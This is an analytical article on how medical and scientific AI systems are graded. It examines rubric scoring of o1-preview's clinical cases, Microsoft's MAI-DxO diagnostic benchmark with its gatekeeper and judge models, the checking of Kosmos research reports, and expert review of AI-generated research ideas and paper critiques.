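The 89% on the management cases has attracted the most criticism. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, the text of a letter to *Science*, argues that the rubrics mostly measure how many things an answer mentions. One question about unexplained weight loss has 19 points across 22 items. A scan of the abdomen and pelvis earns one point, the same as asking whether the patient has enough food. Unnecessary tests lose no points, so a physician who orders the three most useful tests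 will score lower than a model that lists every test.

The scoring of the published cases has the same weakness. In one case, the patient was infected with the bacterium *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*. The o1-preview model listed anthrax as the most likely diagnosis and the correct infection third, but the graders gave it the full five points. In a case of Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder, the model proposed more than 30 tests, including a possible bone marrow biopsy. According to the letter, the graders still rated this plan "helpful" and gave it one of two points.

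The preprint of the management trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), acknowledges that physicians with GPT-4 might have scored higher merely because they wrote more. The published version adjusts for answer length, which reduces the benefit of GPT-4 from 6.5 points to 3.7. The rubrics also cap the credit for many lists. In the atrial fibrillation case, for example, an answer can earn points for at most two of the three extra tests listed.

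Brodeur and colleagues estimate that o1-preview outscored unaided physicians by 48 points. In the length adjustment, each additional 100 characters went with a gain of about 0.3 points. At that rate, verbosity would explain the whole lead only if o1-preview wrote about 16,000 more characters per case, or some 2,500 words. This is a rough estimate, because the relationship may not hold for answers that long and a list can cover more items in fewer words than prose. But GPT-4 also tends to write at length and scored only 42% on the same rubrics, so length alone can't explain o1-preview's score.

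Graders can score the published cases more strictly by counting only the first diagnosis on the list. In 101 cases that physicians had attempted in an earlier study, o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis first in 66.3% and among its first ten in 81.2%. Counting the longer list raised the model's score by about 15 points, but it beat the physicians on both measures.

The letter also points out that o1-preview had no significant advantage on the six unpublished cases, and treats this as a sign that the advantage disappears when scoring is more focused. That inference is weak because six cases with one answer each give an imprecise estimate. The estimated lead over unaided physicians was 20 points, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 41 points.

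The emergency experiment limited each list to five diagnoses. In 67.1% of cases, an exact or very close diagnosis appeared somewhere on o1's list. The letter incorrectly describes this figure as the share of cases in which o1 put the correct diagnosis first. Because a match anywhere on the list counted, o1 could still have benefited from listing more diagnoses if the physicians often named fewer than five.

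A better remedy is to score harmful and unnecessary advice as well as good advice, because a rubric that only adds points could give a high score to an answer with the potential for severe harm. In the management trial, a single blinded reviewer judged that severe harm was possible in 7.7% of the answers physicians gave with GPT-4 and 7.5% of those they gave without it. NOHARM, a benchmark described in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, goes further by having specialists rate every management option in 100 real consultations, with 12,747 ratings of 4,249 options, or three per option. Across 31 models, recommendations with the potential for severe harm occurred in up to 22.2% of cases.

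### Specialty, missing information and actual care

The two physicians compared with o1 in the emergency experiment were internists. *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* objects that emergency physicians have far more practice at listing possible diagnoses from very little information. This is a good reason not to say that o1 beat emergency physicians. The objection is weaker at the later stages, because all the patients went on to general medicine or intensive care, where internists routinely treat illnesses like theirs.

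The graders were also internists, which probably matters less because checking a list for a known diagnosis takes less specialized skill than making the diagnosis. A specialist might be needed when a list names a related disease and the grader has to decide whether it is close enough for a score of 4.

The comparison also used only text. It was fair in that the physicians and o1 received the same text, but the physicians could not examine or talk to the patients, as they normally would. A physician quoted by Spichak says models are good at combining information a physician has already gathered but not at the rest of the diagnostic work. From the second stage on, o1 used the results of an emergency physician's examination.

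The o1 model was least accurate at triage, but its lead over physicians was largest there because they did even worse. Its lower accuracy at triage is consistent with a Mass General Brigham study of 21 models, which found them much better at reaching a final diagnosis than at the open-ended reasoning that comes first (Medical Economics, *Can AI think like a physician?*, 2026).

Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to give a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time. Brodeur and colleagues make a similar point, calling the experiment a proof of concept because emergency physicians often decide who needs help first, what to do immediately and where the patient should go next. A physician who stabilizes a patient without naming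 the disease may have done the job well but would score zero in this experiment.

Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield adds in the same collection of reactions that the study does not analyze which patients the model gets wrong. The model missed 25 of the 76 cases at triage. If those were mostly older patients or people who spoke little English, the model would have a serious problem that its average does not show, but 25 cases are too few to show such a pattern reliably.

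In a later *Nature* study by Ferber and colleagues, summarized in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, an AI system also outperformed physicians. It reached the correct diagnosis in 87.8% of 311 simulated emergency cases, compared with 78.1% for ten physicians. The two studies are not fully independent, because the later one used records from MIMIC-IV, a database of patients at the same Boston hospital. Its cases also covered only eight diagnoses. Adam Rodman, a senior author on the *Science* study, doubts that AI would have done as well with the records of someone who had spent a month in the hospital, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*.

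### What two physicians can certify

Two physicians can grade a system that diagnoses better than they do if they know something the system does not. The graders in the emergency experiment had read the whole record, including what happened weeks later, while o1 had only a triage note. They did not need to make the diagnosis from that note themselves. Microsoft's diagnostic system, which must request information step by step, is also graded against a confirmed diagnosis.

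However, graders can check a diagnosis only against the patient's record. Michigan Public describes a patient with a blood clot in the lungs who improved and then got worse. The medical team suspected that the medication was failing, but the model correctly suggested heart inflammation caused by the patient's lupus, an autoimmune disease. If the hospital had never recognized the inflammation, graders would have marked that suggestion wrong.

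When patients were admitted, o1 missed the reference diagnosis in 14 of the 76 cases. Most of these were probably o1's mistakes, but some could be errors in the reference diagnoses. The two graders were not well suited to find such errors because they had set the reference diagnoses themselves. A specialist with no part in the study could review the 14 cases in a few days.

For the management cases, no later event shows which plan was best. Two physicians can check whether an answer contains most of what a panel of experts thought of, but a plan that improves on the panel's earns no extra credit. o1-preview also scored 89% on management and 97% on the unpublished cases, and received full marks on 78 of 80 written answers, so a newer model has little room to show that it is better.

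The emergency experiment leaves more room for higher scores, but its claim about physicians is based on only two of them. Their scores differed by 5 to 9 percentage points. At admission, the gap between them was larger than o1's lead over the better one, so a third physician might have matched o1 at that stage.

Adding more physicians would take fairly little time. If ten emergency physicians spent five minutes on each of the 76 triage notes, each would need a little over six hours. Each grader would then need about 13 hours to mark the 760 new lists at one minute per list. Adding management cases is harder because each new case needs a panel like the original five experts before anyone can mark an answer.

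## Microsoft's diagnostic system: grading against a known diagnosis

In the Boston emergency experiment, two physicians had to read every record and grade every list. Microsoft used diagnoses that hospitals had already established and published, so a language model could do nearly all the grading. Its test, the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, uses 304 clinicopathological conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In these conferences, doctors discuss a difficult real case and then reveal the diagnosis, usually with laboratory evidence.

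### How the test works

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, turned consecutive cases from 2017 to 2025 into step-by-step encounters. The physician or model making the diagnosis starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to one final diagnosis. One case opens with a 52-year-old man in an Argentine hospital who has a fever, respiratory failure, cloudy areas on lung imaging and an unusually high proportion of red cells in the blood.

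A model called the gatekeeper (OpenAI's o4-mini) has the whole case file, including the diagnosis. It releases a finding only when the participant asks for it, and it rejects vague requests. If the participant orders a test that the patient never had, the gatekeeper invents a result that fits the rest of the case. In early trials it answered "Not Available" instead, but this let participants infer that the real doctors had approached the case differently.

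Another model, the judge (OpenAI's o3), compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a scale that physicians wrote:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | The same disease, or a correct and more specific version of it |
| 4 | The right disease with a minor detail missing or slightly wrong; treatment would hardly change |
| 3 | The right general category with a major error, or the right disease plus an unrelated one |
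| 2 | Only superficial features in common |
| 1 | No meaningful overlap, such as the wrong organ |

Scores of 4 and 5 count as correct. The test also adds up the cost of each diagnosis. It counts each round of questions as a $300 doctor's visit and takes most medical test prices from a large US health system's 2023 list. Ordering every possible test therefore produces a high bill, whereas the management rubrics in the previous study did not penalize doing so.

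### The results in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft's system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), has one language model play five doctors, who propose diagnoses, choose tests, argue against the leading theory, watch the costs and check the work for consistency. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese column, describes a patient with months of falls, weak legs, bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 alone investigated nerve disorders and attributed the symptoms to a combination of causes. MAI-DxO linked the symptoms to an earlier gastric bypass and a diet with little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

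Nori and colleagues reported these results in 2025, with o3 as the model inside MAI-DxO:

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without references | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

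Most of the lead over physicians came from o3, which scored 59 points higher than they did on its own. MAI-DxO added up to seven more points, but its clearer contribution was cutting costs. When given a budget, it was slightly more accurate than o3 alone at less than a third of the cost. But the version that scored 85.5% cost more than twice as much per case as the physicians did.

The 21 physicians attempted only the 56 most recent cases, while the models' scores cover all 304. This difference probably didn't favor the models, because they tended to do better on the recent cases than on the full set.

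A later version of the study, in which MAI-DxO was more than twice as accurate as general physicians, appeared in *Science* on October 22, 2026, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO scored 83% on the journal's cases and 80% on a separate set of emergency cases. A Korean news report, 박's *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026), says physicians were correct on 22% of the journal's cases without references and 36% with textbooks and web searches. They scored 47% on US emergency admissions.

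Access to references therefore narrowed the 61-point gap by 14 points. Nori and colleagues had banned references in 2025 because the journal's cases are online and a search could turn up the answer. If any physicians in the later experiment found a case that way, the 36% score overstates the physicians' diagnostic ability.

The drop from 85.5% to 83% is weak evidence that MAI-DxO got worse, since the two figures differ by only about eight cases and may describe different configurations. Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian report *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, says that MAI-DxO did best with the newer models GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and that much of the improvement came from stronger models rather than from Microsoft's panel of doctors.

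### A stored supply of expert judgement

Recognizing scurvy from a patient's falls and weak legs takes medical skill, but almost anyone can check whether an answer says "scurvy". The patient's doctors did the difficult work before the evaluation existed, when they examined the patient, ordered tests and arrived at a diagnosis. The published case records that diagnosis, so the judge can reuse it to grade every new model.

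This grading method saves a lot of physician time. Nori and colleagues tested 15 models without MAI-DxO on all 304 cases and collected 764 diagnoses from physicians, for a total of more than 5,300 answers. At two minutes per answer, a physician would need about 177 hours to mark them.

A diagnosis confirmed by laboratory evidence is also a better reference answer than one specialist's reasoning. One patient in the test, a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling, had Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder in which abnormal immune cells build up in the organs. Her doctors found a characteristic mutation in the diseased tissue, which gave them physical evidence for the diagnosis that a second specialist's agreement could not have provided.

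The case selection also avoids the filter that raised the share of wrong answers in the answer key of *Humanity's Last Exam*. Nori and colleagues took the journal's cases in order, so cases with a wrong diagnosis were no more likely to be included than cases with a right one.

Cases become less useful as tests over time, however, because a model trained after a case is published may have learned the answer, and the 304 cases amount to about 36 a year. Nori and colleagues hid the 56 most recent cases from the developers until the methods were final, and most of those cases were published after the tested models' training data ended. On these, MAI-DxO with o3 and no budget limit got 47 right, or 83.9%, with a margin of error of about ten points. A year of new cases is therefore enough to show that a system is far better than a generalist, but not to distinguish between two good systems.

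Hospital records are a much larger source of cases, but they are harder to use. Someone has to read each record to establish what the patient had, as the two physicians did in Boston, and the evidence is often weaker than in a case chosen for publication.

### Checking the judge

The judge still needs some medical knowledge. Nori and colleagues say that one physician might call a condition "bacterial endocarditis" and another might call it "infective endocarditis due to Staphylococcus aureus," and both might treat it identically. An infectious-disease specialist might object that the choice of antibiotic depends on the bacterium. Many of the judge's hard decisions are like this one, a choice between a 3 and a 4.

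To test the judge, Microsoft's own physicians graded 56 diagnoses from the most accurate version of MAI-DxO and 56 from the human participants. After reducing all scores to correct or incorrect, Nori and colleagues found a kappa of 0.70 between the judge and the physicians for the system's diagnoses and 0.87 for the human ones. The judge and the physicians disagreed on five of the 112 diagnoses, and in four of those the physicians thought the judge had been too strict.

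The two kappas are consistent with three disagreements about the system's diagnoses and two about the human ones, or agreement rates of 95% and 96%. The system's kappa is lower because nearly all its diagnoses were correct, not because the judge was much worse at marking them.

This also means the physicians rejected only four or five of the system's diagnoses, too few to show how well the judge detects the system's mistakes. Including the human diagnoses, they rejected 51 of 112, and the judge accepted only one of those 51. With a sample this small, the judge's true rate of accepting wrong diagnoses could be as high as 10%. At that rate, MAI-DxO's 85.5% would fall to about 84%, and the diagnosing physicians' 19.9% to about 11%, so the judge's leniency can't explain the gap between them.

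The same model, o3, judged the diagnoses and powered the best system, so it might have favored its own phrasing. The check by the developer's physicians is somewhat reassuring, because it found that the judge wrongly rejected two or three of the system's correct diagnoses and wrongly accepted at most one. A check by an outside panel that didn't know who had made each diagnosis would be more convincing.

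Agreement of about 95% is far above the 77.5% among HealthBench's physicians when they graded open-ended advice. The tasks differ in many ways, but a known diagnosis probably removes most of what physicians would otherwise disagree about.

### Findings that the gatekeeper invented

Even with a reliable judge, scores would be misleading if the gatekeeper gave away the answer. Nori and colleagues asked physicians to look for inappropriate hints in 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, some real and some invented. The physicians flagged eight, but after discussing them agreed that none had leaked the diagnosis. A check of this size could still miss a rare problem. If one reply in 300 gave away the answer, the check would have an 18% chance of finding no leaks, yet about one case in twenty would be affected at the rate physicians made requests.

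Reviewers can recognize a hint, but they can't check whether an invented finding is true, because nobody ran the test. The diagnosis of the woman with Erdheim-Chester disease depended heavily on such findings. MAI-DxO first suspected IgG4-related disease, another rare disorder, and ordered a blood test for it. The gatekeeper invented a normal result, and MAI-DxO moved Erdheim-Chester disease to the top of its list. It then ordered a biopsy near the kidney and stated which cells would prove the diagnosis. The gatekeeper invented a biopsy report with exactly those cells. It also invented leg X-rays with typical bone changes. Of the results that settled the case, only the mutation came from the patient's published record.

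These invented findings may well match what her doctors would have seen, but a gatekeeper that has been given the diagnosis may also return clearer evidence than a hospital would get. A real biopsy can miss the diseased tissue, and a patient with a rare disease can have a normal X-ray.

Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, looked for this effect in the records of 27,489 emergency admissions. They had several models invent laboratory results with and without knowing the diagnosis, then used statistical classifiers trained on real results to measure how strongly each set pointed to the right disease. Knowing the diagnosis made almost no difference, at most 1.4 percentage points. The invented results were also less informative than real ones, especially those from general-purpose models prompted to act as gatekeepers.

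However, Zhu and colleagues also ran an exploratory analysis of 175 cases in which laboratory tests usually settle the diagnosis. A diagnosing model received either the patients' real test results or results invented by a gatekeeper that had the full record and the diagnosis. The model's top five diagnoses included the right disease more often with the invented results, by 8 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the gatekeeper made unusual patients look typical. When a real result was normal but patients with that disease usually have an abnormal one, the gatekeeper invented the abnormal result 61% of the time.

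Neither finding settles the question for Microsoft's test. Zhu and colleagues used smaller open models instead of o4-mini and tested only laboratory results. Biopsy reports are written in prose, which gives a gatekeeper more ways to hint at the answer than laboratory results do.

The description of the case had a much larger effect. Four models made the right diagnosis 25.4% of the time from information recorded when the patient arrived, and 39.7% of the time from the kind of summary test-makers write afterwards. Deleting disease names did not narrow the gap. The gap is an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, because the records lacked the notes a doctor would have taken on arrival.

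People wrote the openings of Microsoft's cases after the diagnosis was known. The Erdheim-Chester opening mentions thickened tissue behind the abdominal organs and around the heart and blood vessels, which the woman's doctors had found with CT and MRI scans. MAI-DxO received this clue before it had asked a question or paid for a scan. The physicians in the experiment read the same openings, so such clues affect the comparison with them less than they affect the 83% itself. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments with six interactive systems, later summaries raised every system's score but hardly changed their ranking. Zhu and colleagues didn't test whether physicians gain as much from such clues as models do.

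### Whether generalists were the right comparison

*The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), Microsoft's June 2025 announcement, compared MAI-DxO with "a group of experienced physicians". The 21 physicians had a median of 12 years' experience, but 17 worked in primary care and the other four were hospital generalists. According to 박, TechCrunch objected in 2026 that specialists or teams normally handle cases this difficult.

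Nori and colleagues largely concede the point, calling it unrealistic to expect one doctor to master the full range of cases. They ask whether AI should be compared with individual doctors or with a hospital's whole team. A family doctor who suspects an unusual cancer can provide excellent care by referring the patient to an oncologist, but a physician who stopped at the referral in this test would be marked wrong.

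Doctors eventually reached all 304 diagnoses, so in a sense the specialists scored 100%, compared with MAI-DxO's 83%. The comparison is unfair to MAI-DxO because the doctors could examine the patient and take weeks over the case, and the journal may never have published cases they couldn't solve.

A fairer experiment would give specialists the same gatekeeper. Assigning each case to the right specialist in advance would reveal part of the answer, because a cardiologist would know to look for heart disease. Instead, a generalist could start each case and refer it to a specialist of their choice. The physicians in the 2025 experiment spent only 11.8 minutes per case on average, so even three such teams could work through the 56 recent cases in a modest amount of time. They would probably score well above 36%, but it is hard to guess whether they would reach 83%.

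The comparison with generalists is the useful one for a clinic with no specialists nearby, though such a clinic may also lack the scans and genetic tests that MAI-DxO can order freely in the simulation. The emergency admissions may be a better guide to ordinary hospital work than the journal's cases, and MAI-DxO's lead was smaller on them, at 33 points compared with 47.

The objection affects Microsoft's claims about physicians more than the grading. MAI-DxO would still have scored 83% if no physician had taken part, because the judge compares each answer with the published diagnosis.

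### What a known diagnosis cannot grade

A correct diagnosis does not show that the patient would have received good care. The test ends when the participant names the disease, so it doesn't cover treatment. Cost is also a poor measure of how well the participant chose medical tests. The price of the biopsy near the woman's kidney doesn't include the pain or the risk of bleeding, and Nori and colleagues acknowledge that a practical system must weigh such harms.

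A correct final answer can also hide weak reasoning. The Mass General Brigham study mentioned earlier dealt with this by scoring several parts of clinical reasoning separately, according to HealthDay (2026). A panel of physicians could read the transcripts and grade the reasoning, but they would have no known answer to grade it against.

If a published diagnosis is wrong, a correct answer counts as a mistake. Such errors should be rare, since the journal's cases are probably among the best documented in medicine, but they matter more as scores rise. At 85.5%, MAI-DxO missed about 44 cases. If 3% of the published diagnoses were wrong, those errors could account for nine of the misses.

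Incomplete published diagnoses cause a similar problem. A more specific version of the published disease earns full marks, but adding an unrelated disease lowers the score to 3. If the hospital had missed a second, unrelated illness and MAI-DxO found it, the judge would mark the whole answer incorrect.

The test also includes no healthy patients or patients with minor complaints that go away by themselves, so it cannot measure false alarms. A system that wrongly diagnosed a rare disease in 2% of ordinary patients would frighten 200 people in every 10,000, and perhaps send them for biopsies, but its score on this test would not change.

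According to 박, Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, where the earlier emergency experiment took place. The researchers will have to wait for each diagnosis, and some patients will never get one. If a patient's fever clears up after a week and no one finds the cause, the graders will have no reference answer to compare with the system's.

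## AI research reports that only a few specialists can check

Graders can compare a diagnostic answer with a confirmed diagnosis, but they have no reference answer for a report of a new scientific finding, because nobody knew the result beforehand. They can read the report and judge it, repeat the work behind it, or wait for other research to confirm or contradict it.

Kosmos is an AI system that writes reports of this kind. Edison Scientific, a commercial offshoot of FutureHouse, developed it, according to *Announcing Kosmos* (Rodriques and Hinks, 2025). A scientist supplies a dataset and a research objective, and Kosmos spends up to 12 hours analyzing the data, searching the literature and choosing what to investigate next. An average run produces 42,000 lines of code and covers 1,500 papers, according to the technical report, *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025).

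In one run, the dataset listed the amounts of small molecules in mouse brains. Researchers had activated neurons that lower body temperature, which protects the brain from injury, and wanted to know which chemical changes might explain the protection. Kosmos concluded that the cold brains were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, which takes less energy than making new ones. The researchers had reached the same conclusion in work they had not yet published.

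A typical run produces three or four accounts of a discovery, each with about 25 claims. Every claim links to the code or paper it is based on.

### How scientists marked 102 statements

Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and asked outside scientists to mark each one as supported or refuted. The scientists could read the report but not the code or papers it cited, so they had to find their own evidence. The counts below are the whole numbers that fit the published percentages.

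| Kind of statement | What the evaluator did | Supported | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Analyzed the dataset again | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | Searched for papers on the claim | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | Judged from the report whether the inference was reasonable | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

The sample includes only 19 interpretations, so the true accuracy for interpretations could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The accuracy gap between interpretation and data analysis is still unlikely to be due to chance.

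The meaning of "refuted" differs by row. For data analysis, the evaluator's own result had to contradict the claim. An interpretation counted as refuted if it did not follow reasonably from the report, even if it might be true. Evaluators could at first answer "unsure", but when a statement was unclear, Mitchener and colleagues clarified it and asked for a definite verdict.

Mitchener and colleagues give no agreement rate between evaluators, so readers cannot tell how many verdicts a second scientist would have reversed. The evaluators also knew that an AI had written the reports, and they graded no human-written statements for comparison. Scientists often overinterpret their own data, so a published paper might not have scored much above 58% on the same test.

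### What each kind of statement requires

One refuted data-analysis statement was about mice that the researchers had kept warm. Kosmos reported a strong correlation between carnosine, a small molecule found in the brain, and the share of polyunsaturated fats in a membrane lipid. The evaluator repeated the analysis, found a weak correlation that could easily be due to chance, and concluded that Kosmos had mixed up the values for some of the mice. Even a leading expert on carnosine could not have found this error by reading the report, because finding it required repeating the analysis, which anyone who can program and knows the usual statistics could do.

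Checking a literature claim takes some knowledge of the subject as well as a search. Kosmos stated that carnosine has specialized roles at the cell membrane, and the evaluator objected that carnosine dissolves in water and also protects proteins away from the membrane. Evaluators can be careless too. For another claim, the evaluator cited support from several experiments on breast cancer and heart tissue, but the two links provided lead to the same paper.

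The interpretations needed the rarest experts. Polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of the membrane lipid in the cold mice and 30.0% in the warm mice. Kosmos interpreted this difference as an adaptation to cold that could help preserve the membranes. Repeating the calculation would confirm both percentages, but it takes a lipid biologist to judge whether a one-percentage-point difference matters to a membrane. The evaluator doubted that it does. The written explanation ends with the statement that there is not enough information, yet the verdict is "refuted".

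The nucleotide finding had a similar problem. Kosmos tried to rule out that the brain was making new nucleotides, but the dataset recorded only how much of each molecule was present at one moment. Mitchener and colleagues point out that settling the question would take measurements over time. A programmer could have reproduced all of Kosmos's correlations without noticing this limitation.

The interpretations were probably the quickest statements to mark, since evaluators had instructions to assume that the context was correct and not to analyze any data. Marking them takes little of an expert's time, but few experts can do it. *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (2025) relied on a panel of 12 specialists to test AI answers about one family of superconductors, and the panelists had differing views on which aspects of the field matter most.

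The pool of qualified graders can be even smaller. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), researchers each judged three anonymized AI-written follow-ups to their own published papers. Few people are better qualified, but part of their task was to judge whether each follow-up came near the standard of the original, and they are hardly neutral about that.

Repeating all the work behind a Kosmos run with three or four accounts of discoveries could take an expert 48 to 72 hours. Each account draws on eight or nine separate analyses and literature searches, which makes 24 to 36 in total. The estimate uses Mitchener and colleagues' assumption that an expert needs two hours for one data analysis, and it assumes that a literature search takes as long. At 79.4% accuracy, about five of the 25 claims in each account would be wrong, and a reader would not know which ones.

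### An outside check of three hypotheses

*When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) describes an independent check of three hypotheses that Kosmos proposed in radiation biology. Nusrat and Nusrat rebuilt each analysis, then tested how well randomly chosen genes would have done in place of the ones Kosmos picked.

The first hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes would respond more strongly to radiation. The data showed a weak correlation in the opposite direction, and 76% of random gene sets produced one at least as strong. Nusrat and Nusrat call the hypothesis false, but the dataset covered only four types of cell, too few to settle the matter. With four data points, even a perfect ranking would arise by chance one time in twelve, so a statistician could have dismissed this finding by checking the sample size.

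The second hypothesis was that two genes, OGT and CDO1, would predict how breast cancer cells respond. OGT did no better than a typical random gene. CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70 with the response across 16 cell types, which only 39 of 10,000 random genes matched. Nusrat and Nusrat count the CDO1 result as the one well-supported discovery. The third hypothesis was that a set of 12 genes would predict whether prostate cancer returns. The set beat 98% of random sets on one measure but was unremarkable on another.

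The evidence for CDO1 is weaker than it looks. If Kosmos had searched thousands of genes for a strong correlation, it would have found dozens as strong as this one by chance. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they used the same datasets as Kosmos, so repeating the analysis could expose a mistake in the calculation but not a coincidence in the data.

### Research ideas before and after someone tried them

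Two experiments at Stanford University show how much a grade can change once somebody has carried out the research. Both concern new ways of prompting language models.

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared research proposals written by people with proposals from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 49 human writers, all researchers, each wrote one proposal and spent 5.5 hours on average. The system generated 4,000 ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and ranked them. A model rewrote all the proposals in one style, and 79 researchers then reviewed them without knowing who had written which. The 298 reviews took about 32 minutes each, or 157 hours in total.

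The reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. Overall scores did not differ significantly between the human ideas and the AI ideas that the system itself ranked highest.

The reviewers showed little agreement about individual ideas. Si and colleagues split the reviewers of each idea into two groups, used one group's scores to pick the top and bottom quarters, and checked whether the other group's scores also separated those ideas into high and low in the same way. The two groups agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the same measure, agreement among reviewers of finished papers was 66.0% at one major AI conference and 71.9% at another. Rescaled like kappa, so that guessing counts as 0, the three figures are 0.12, 0.32 and 0.44.

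In the second experiment, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea from the first experiment. People had written 19 of these ideas and the AI had written 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each, about 4,400 hours in all, and wrote short papers on the results. They could adjust details of the experiments but not the central method. Another 58 researchers wrote 181 blind reviews of the papers and code, spending an average of 52.5 minutes on each review.

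| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas on paper | AI ideas carried out | Human ideas on paper | Human ideas carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas ended with higher scores on each, but with 43 projects those differences could be due to chance. The new reviewers do not seem to have been much harsher in general, because the human ideas' scores barely changed except on overall quality.

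Part of the drop would probably have happened anyway. The 24 AI ideas in the second experiment had scored 6.00 for expected effectiveness, while the average for all the AI ideas was about 5.5. Ideas that one set of reviewers rates unusually highly tend to get lower scores from the next set. That could account for half a point of the 1.9-point drop in effectiveness.

An idea's score on paper barely predicted its later score. The correlation between the two overall scores was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. These are rough estimates from small samples, and reviewers who disagree this much would weaken any correlation.

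Carrying out the ideas exposed problems that the first reviewers had rarely mentioned, such as missing comparisons with existing methods and high computing costs. One AI proposal called for a dataset that does not exist. A reviewer could have found this out by searching for it, but anyone running the experiment was certain to find out. Reviewers were excited by another proposal because it promised ratings by native speakers of several languages. To save time and money, the researcher who carried it out had a model do the rating instead, and a later reviewer criticized the lack of human ratings. Researchers replaced the human evaluations in six AI ideas this way, but excluding those ideas hardly changes the results.

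The second group of reviewers also graded by reading, but they had better evidence because someone else had spent 103 hours producing it. Producing such evidence takes few resources in this field, since one person with a computer can test a prompt. A similar experiment on ideas in cell biology would need laboratories and might take years.

Newer AI-generated ideas are not much easier to judge on paper. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts voted more than 6,000 times on which of two AI-generated ideas was better, and agreed 56.8% of the time. Even so, the ranking of the systems hardly changed when half of the experts were left out. The clinicians who compared medical AI products showed the same pattern of low agreement and stable rankings.

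### Scientists who marked AI criticisms of papers

Most graders in these experiments were AI researchers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) covers the physical, biological and health sciences. In it, 45 scientists spent 469 hours grading 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers, mostly from *Nature Communications*. The criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and three AI models, and each scientist graded criticisms of papers in their own subfield.

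One AI criticism of a program that simulates how molecules move was that it could crash if some of the molecular shapes it had learned from were too similar. The criticism included a description of a small test that produced the crash. A scientist could repeat that test in minutes, but judging whether the weakness matters in practice requires experience with such simulations.

Kim and colleagues had two scientists mark 908 of the criticisms:

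| Question | Agreement rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Is the criticism correct? | 85.8% | 0.28 |
| How significant is it, on three levels? | 59.9% | 0.31 |
| Does it give enough evidence? | 88.0% | 0.12 |

The first row implies that the scientists marked about 89% of the criticisms as correct, and that when one scientist marked a criticism as incorrect, the second agreed only about 36% of the time. A poor specialty match can't easily explain the low agreement, because Kim and colleagues matched scientists to papers by subfield.

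Scientists agreed more about the AI models' criticisms, with a kappa of 0.47 for correctness. By the same calculation, a second scientist agreed with an "incorrect" mark about 54% of the time. The models had to state each claim separately and quote evidence for it, which may have made their mistakes easier to spot.

By these marks, GPT-5.2 did better than the best human reviewer of each paper, with 60.0% of its criticisms meeting all three standards, compared with 48.2% of the reviewers'. The scientists judged whether the criticisms were sound but did not repeat the papers' research.

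### Whether reading is enough

Reading is often enough to reject a report. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two researchers reviewed AI agents' attempts at research from their own AI papers and gave them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. They could tell without rerunning anything that the experiments were poorly motivated and the reasoning was weak. Both also complained that the writing made it hard to work out what the agents had done, so even a bad report can take a long time to read.

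A favorable reading of a report is weak evidence that its results are correct. *BIABench* (2026) tests AI agents on the analysis of microscope images and scores both their process and their results. Five runs scored 0.74 to 0.82 out of 1 for process but below 0.1 for results. Someone who looked only at the code, figures and logs could have mistaken these runs for competent work.

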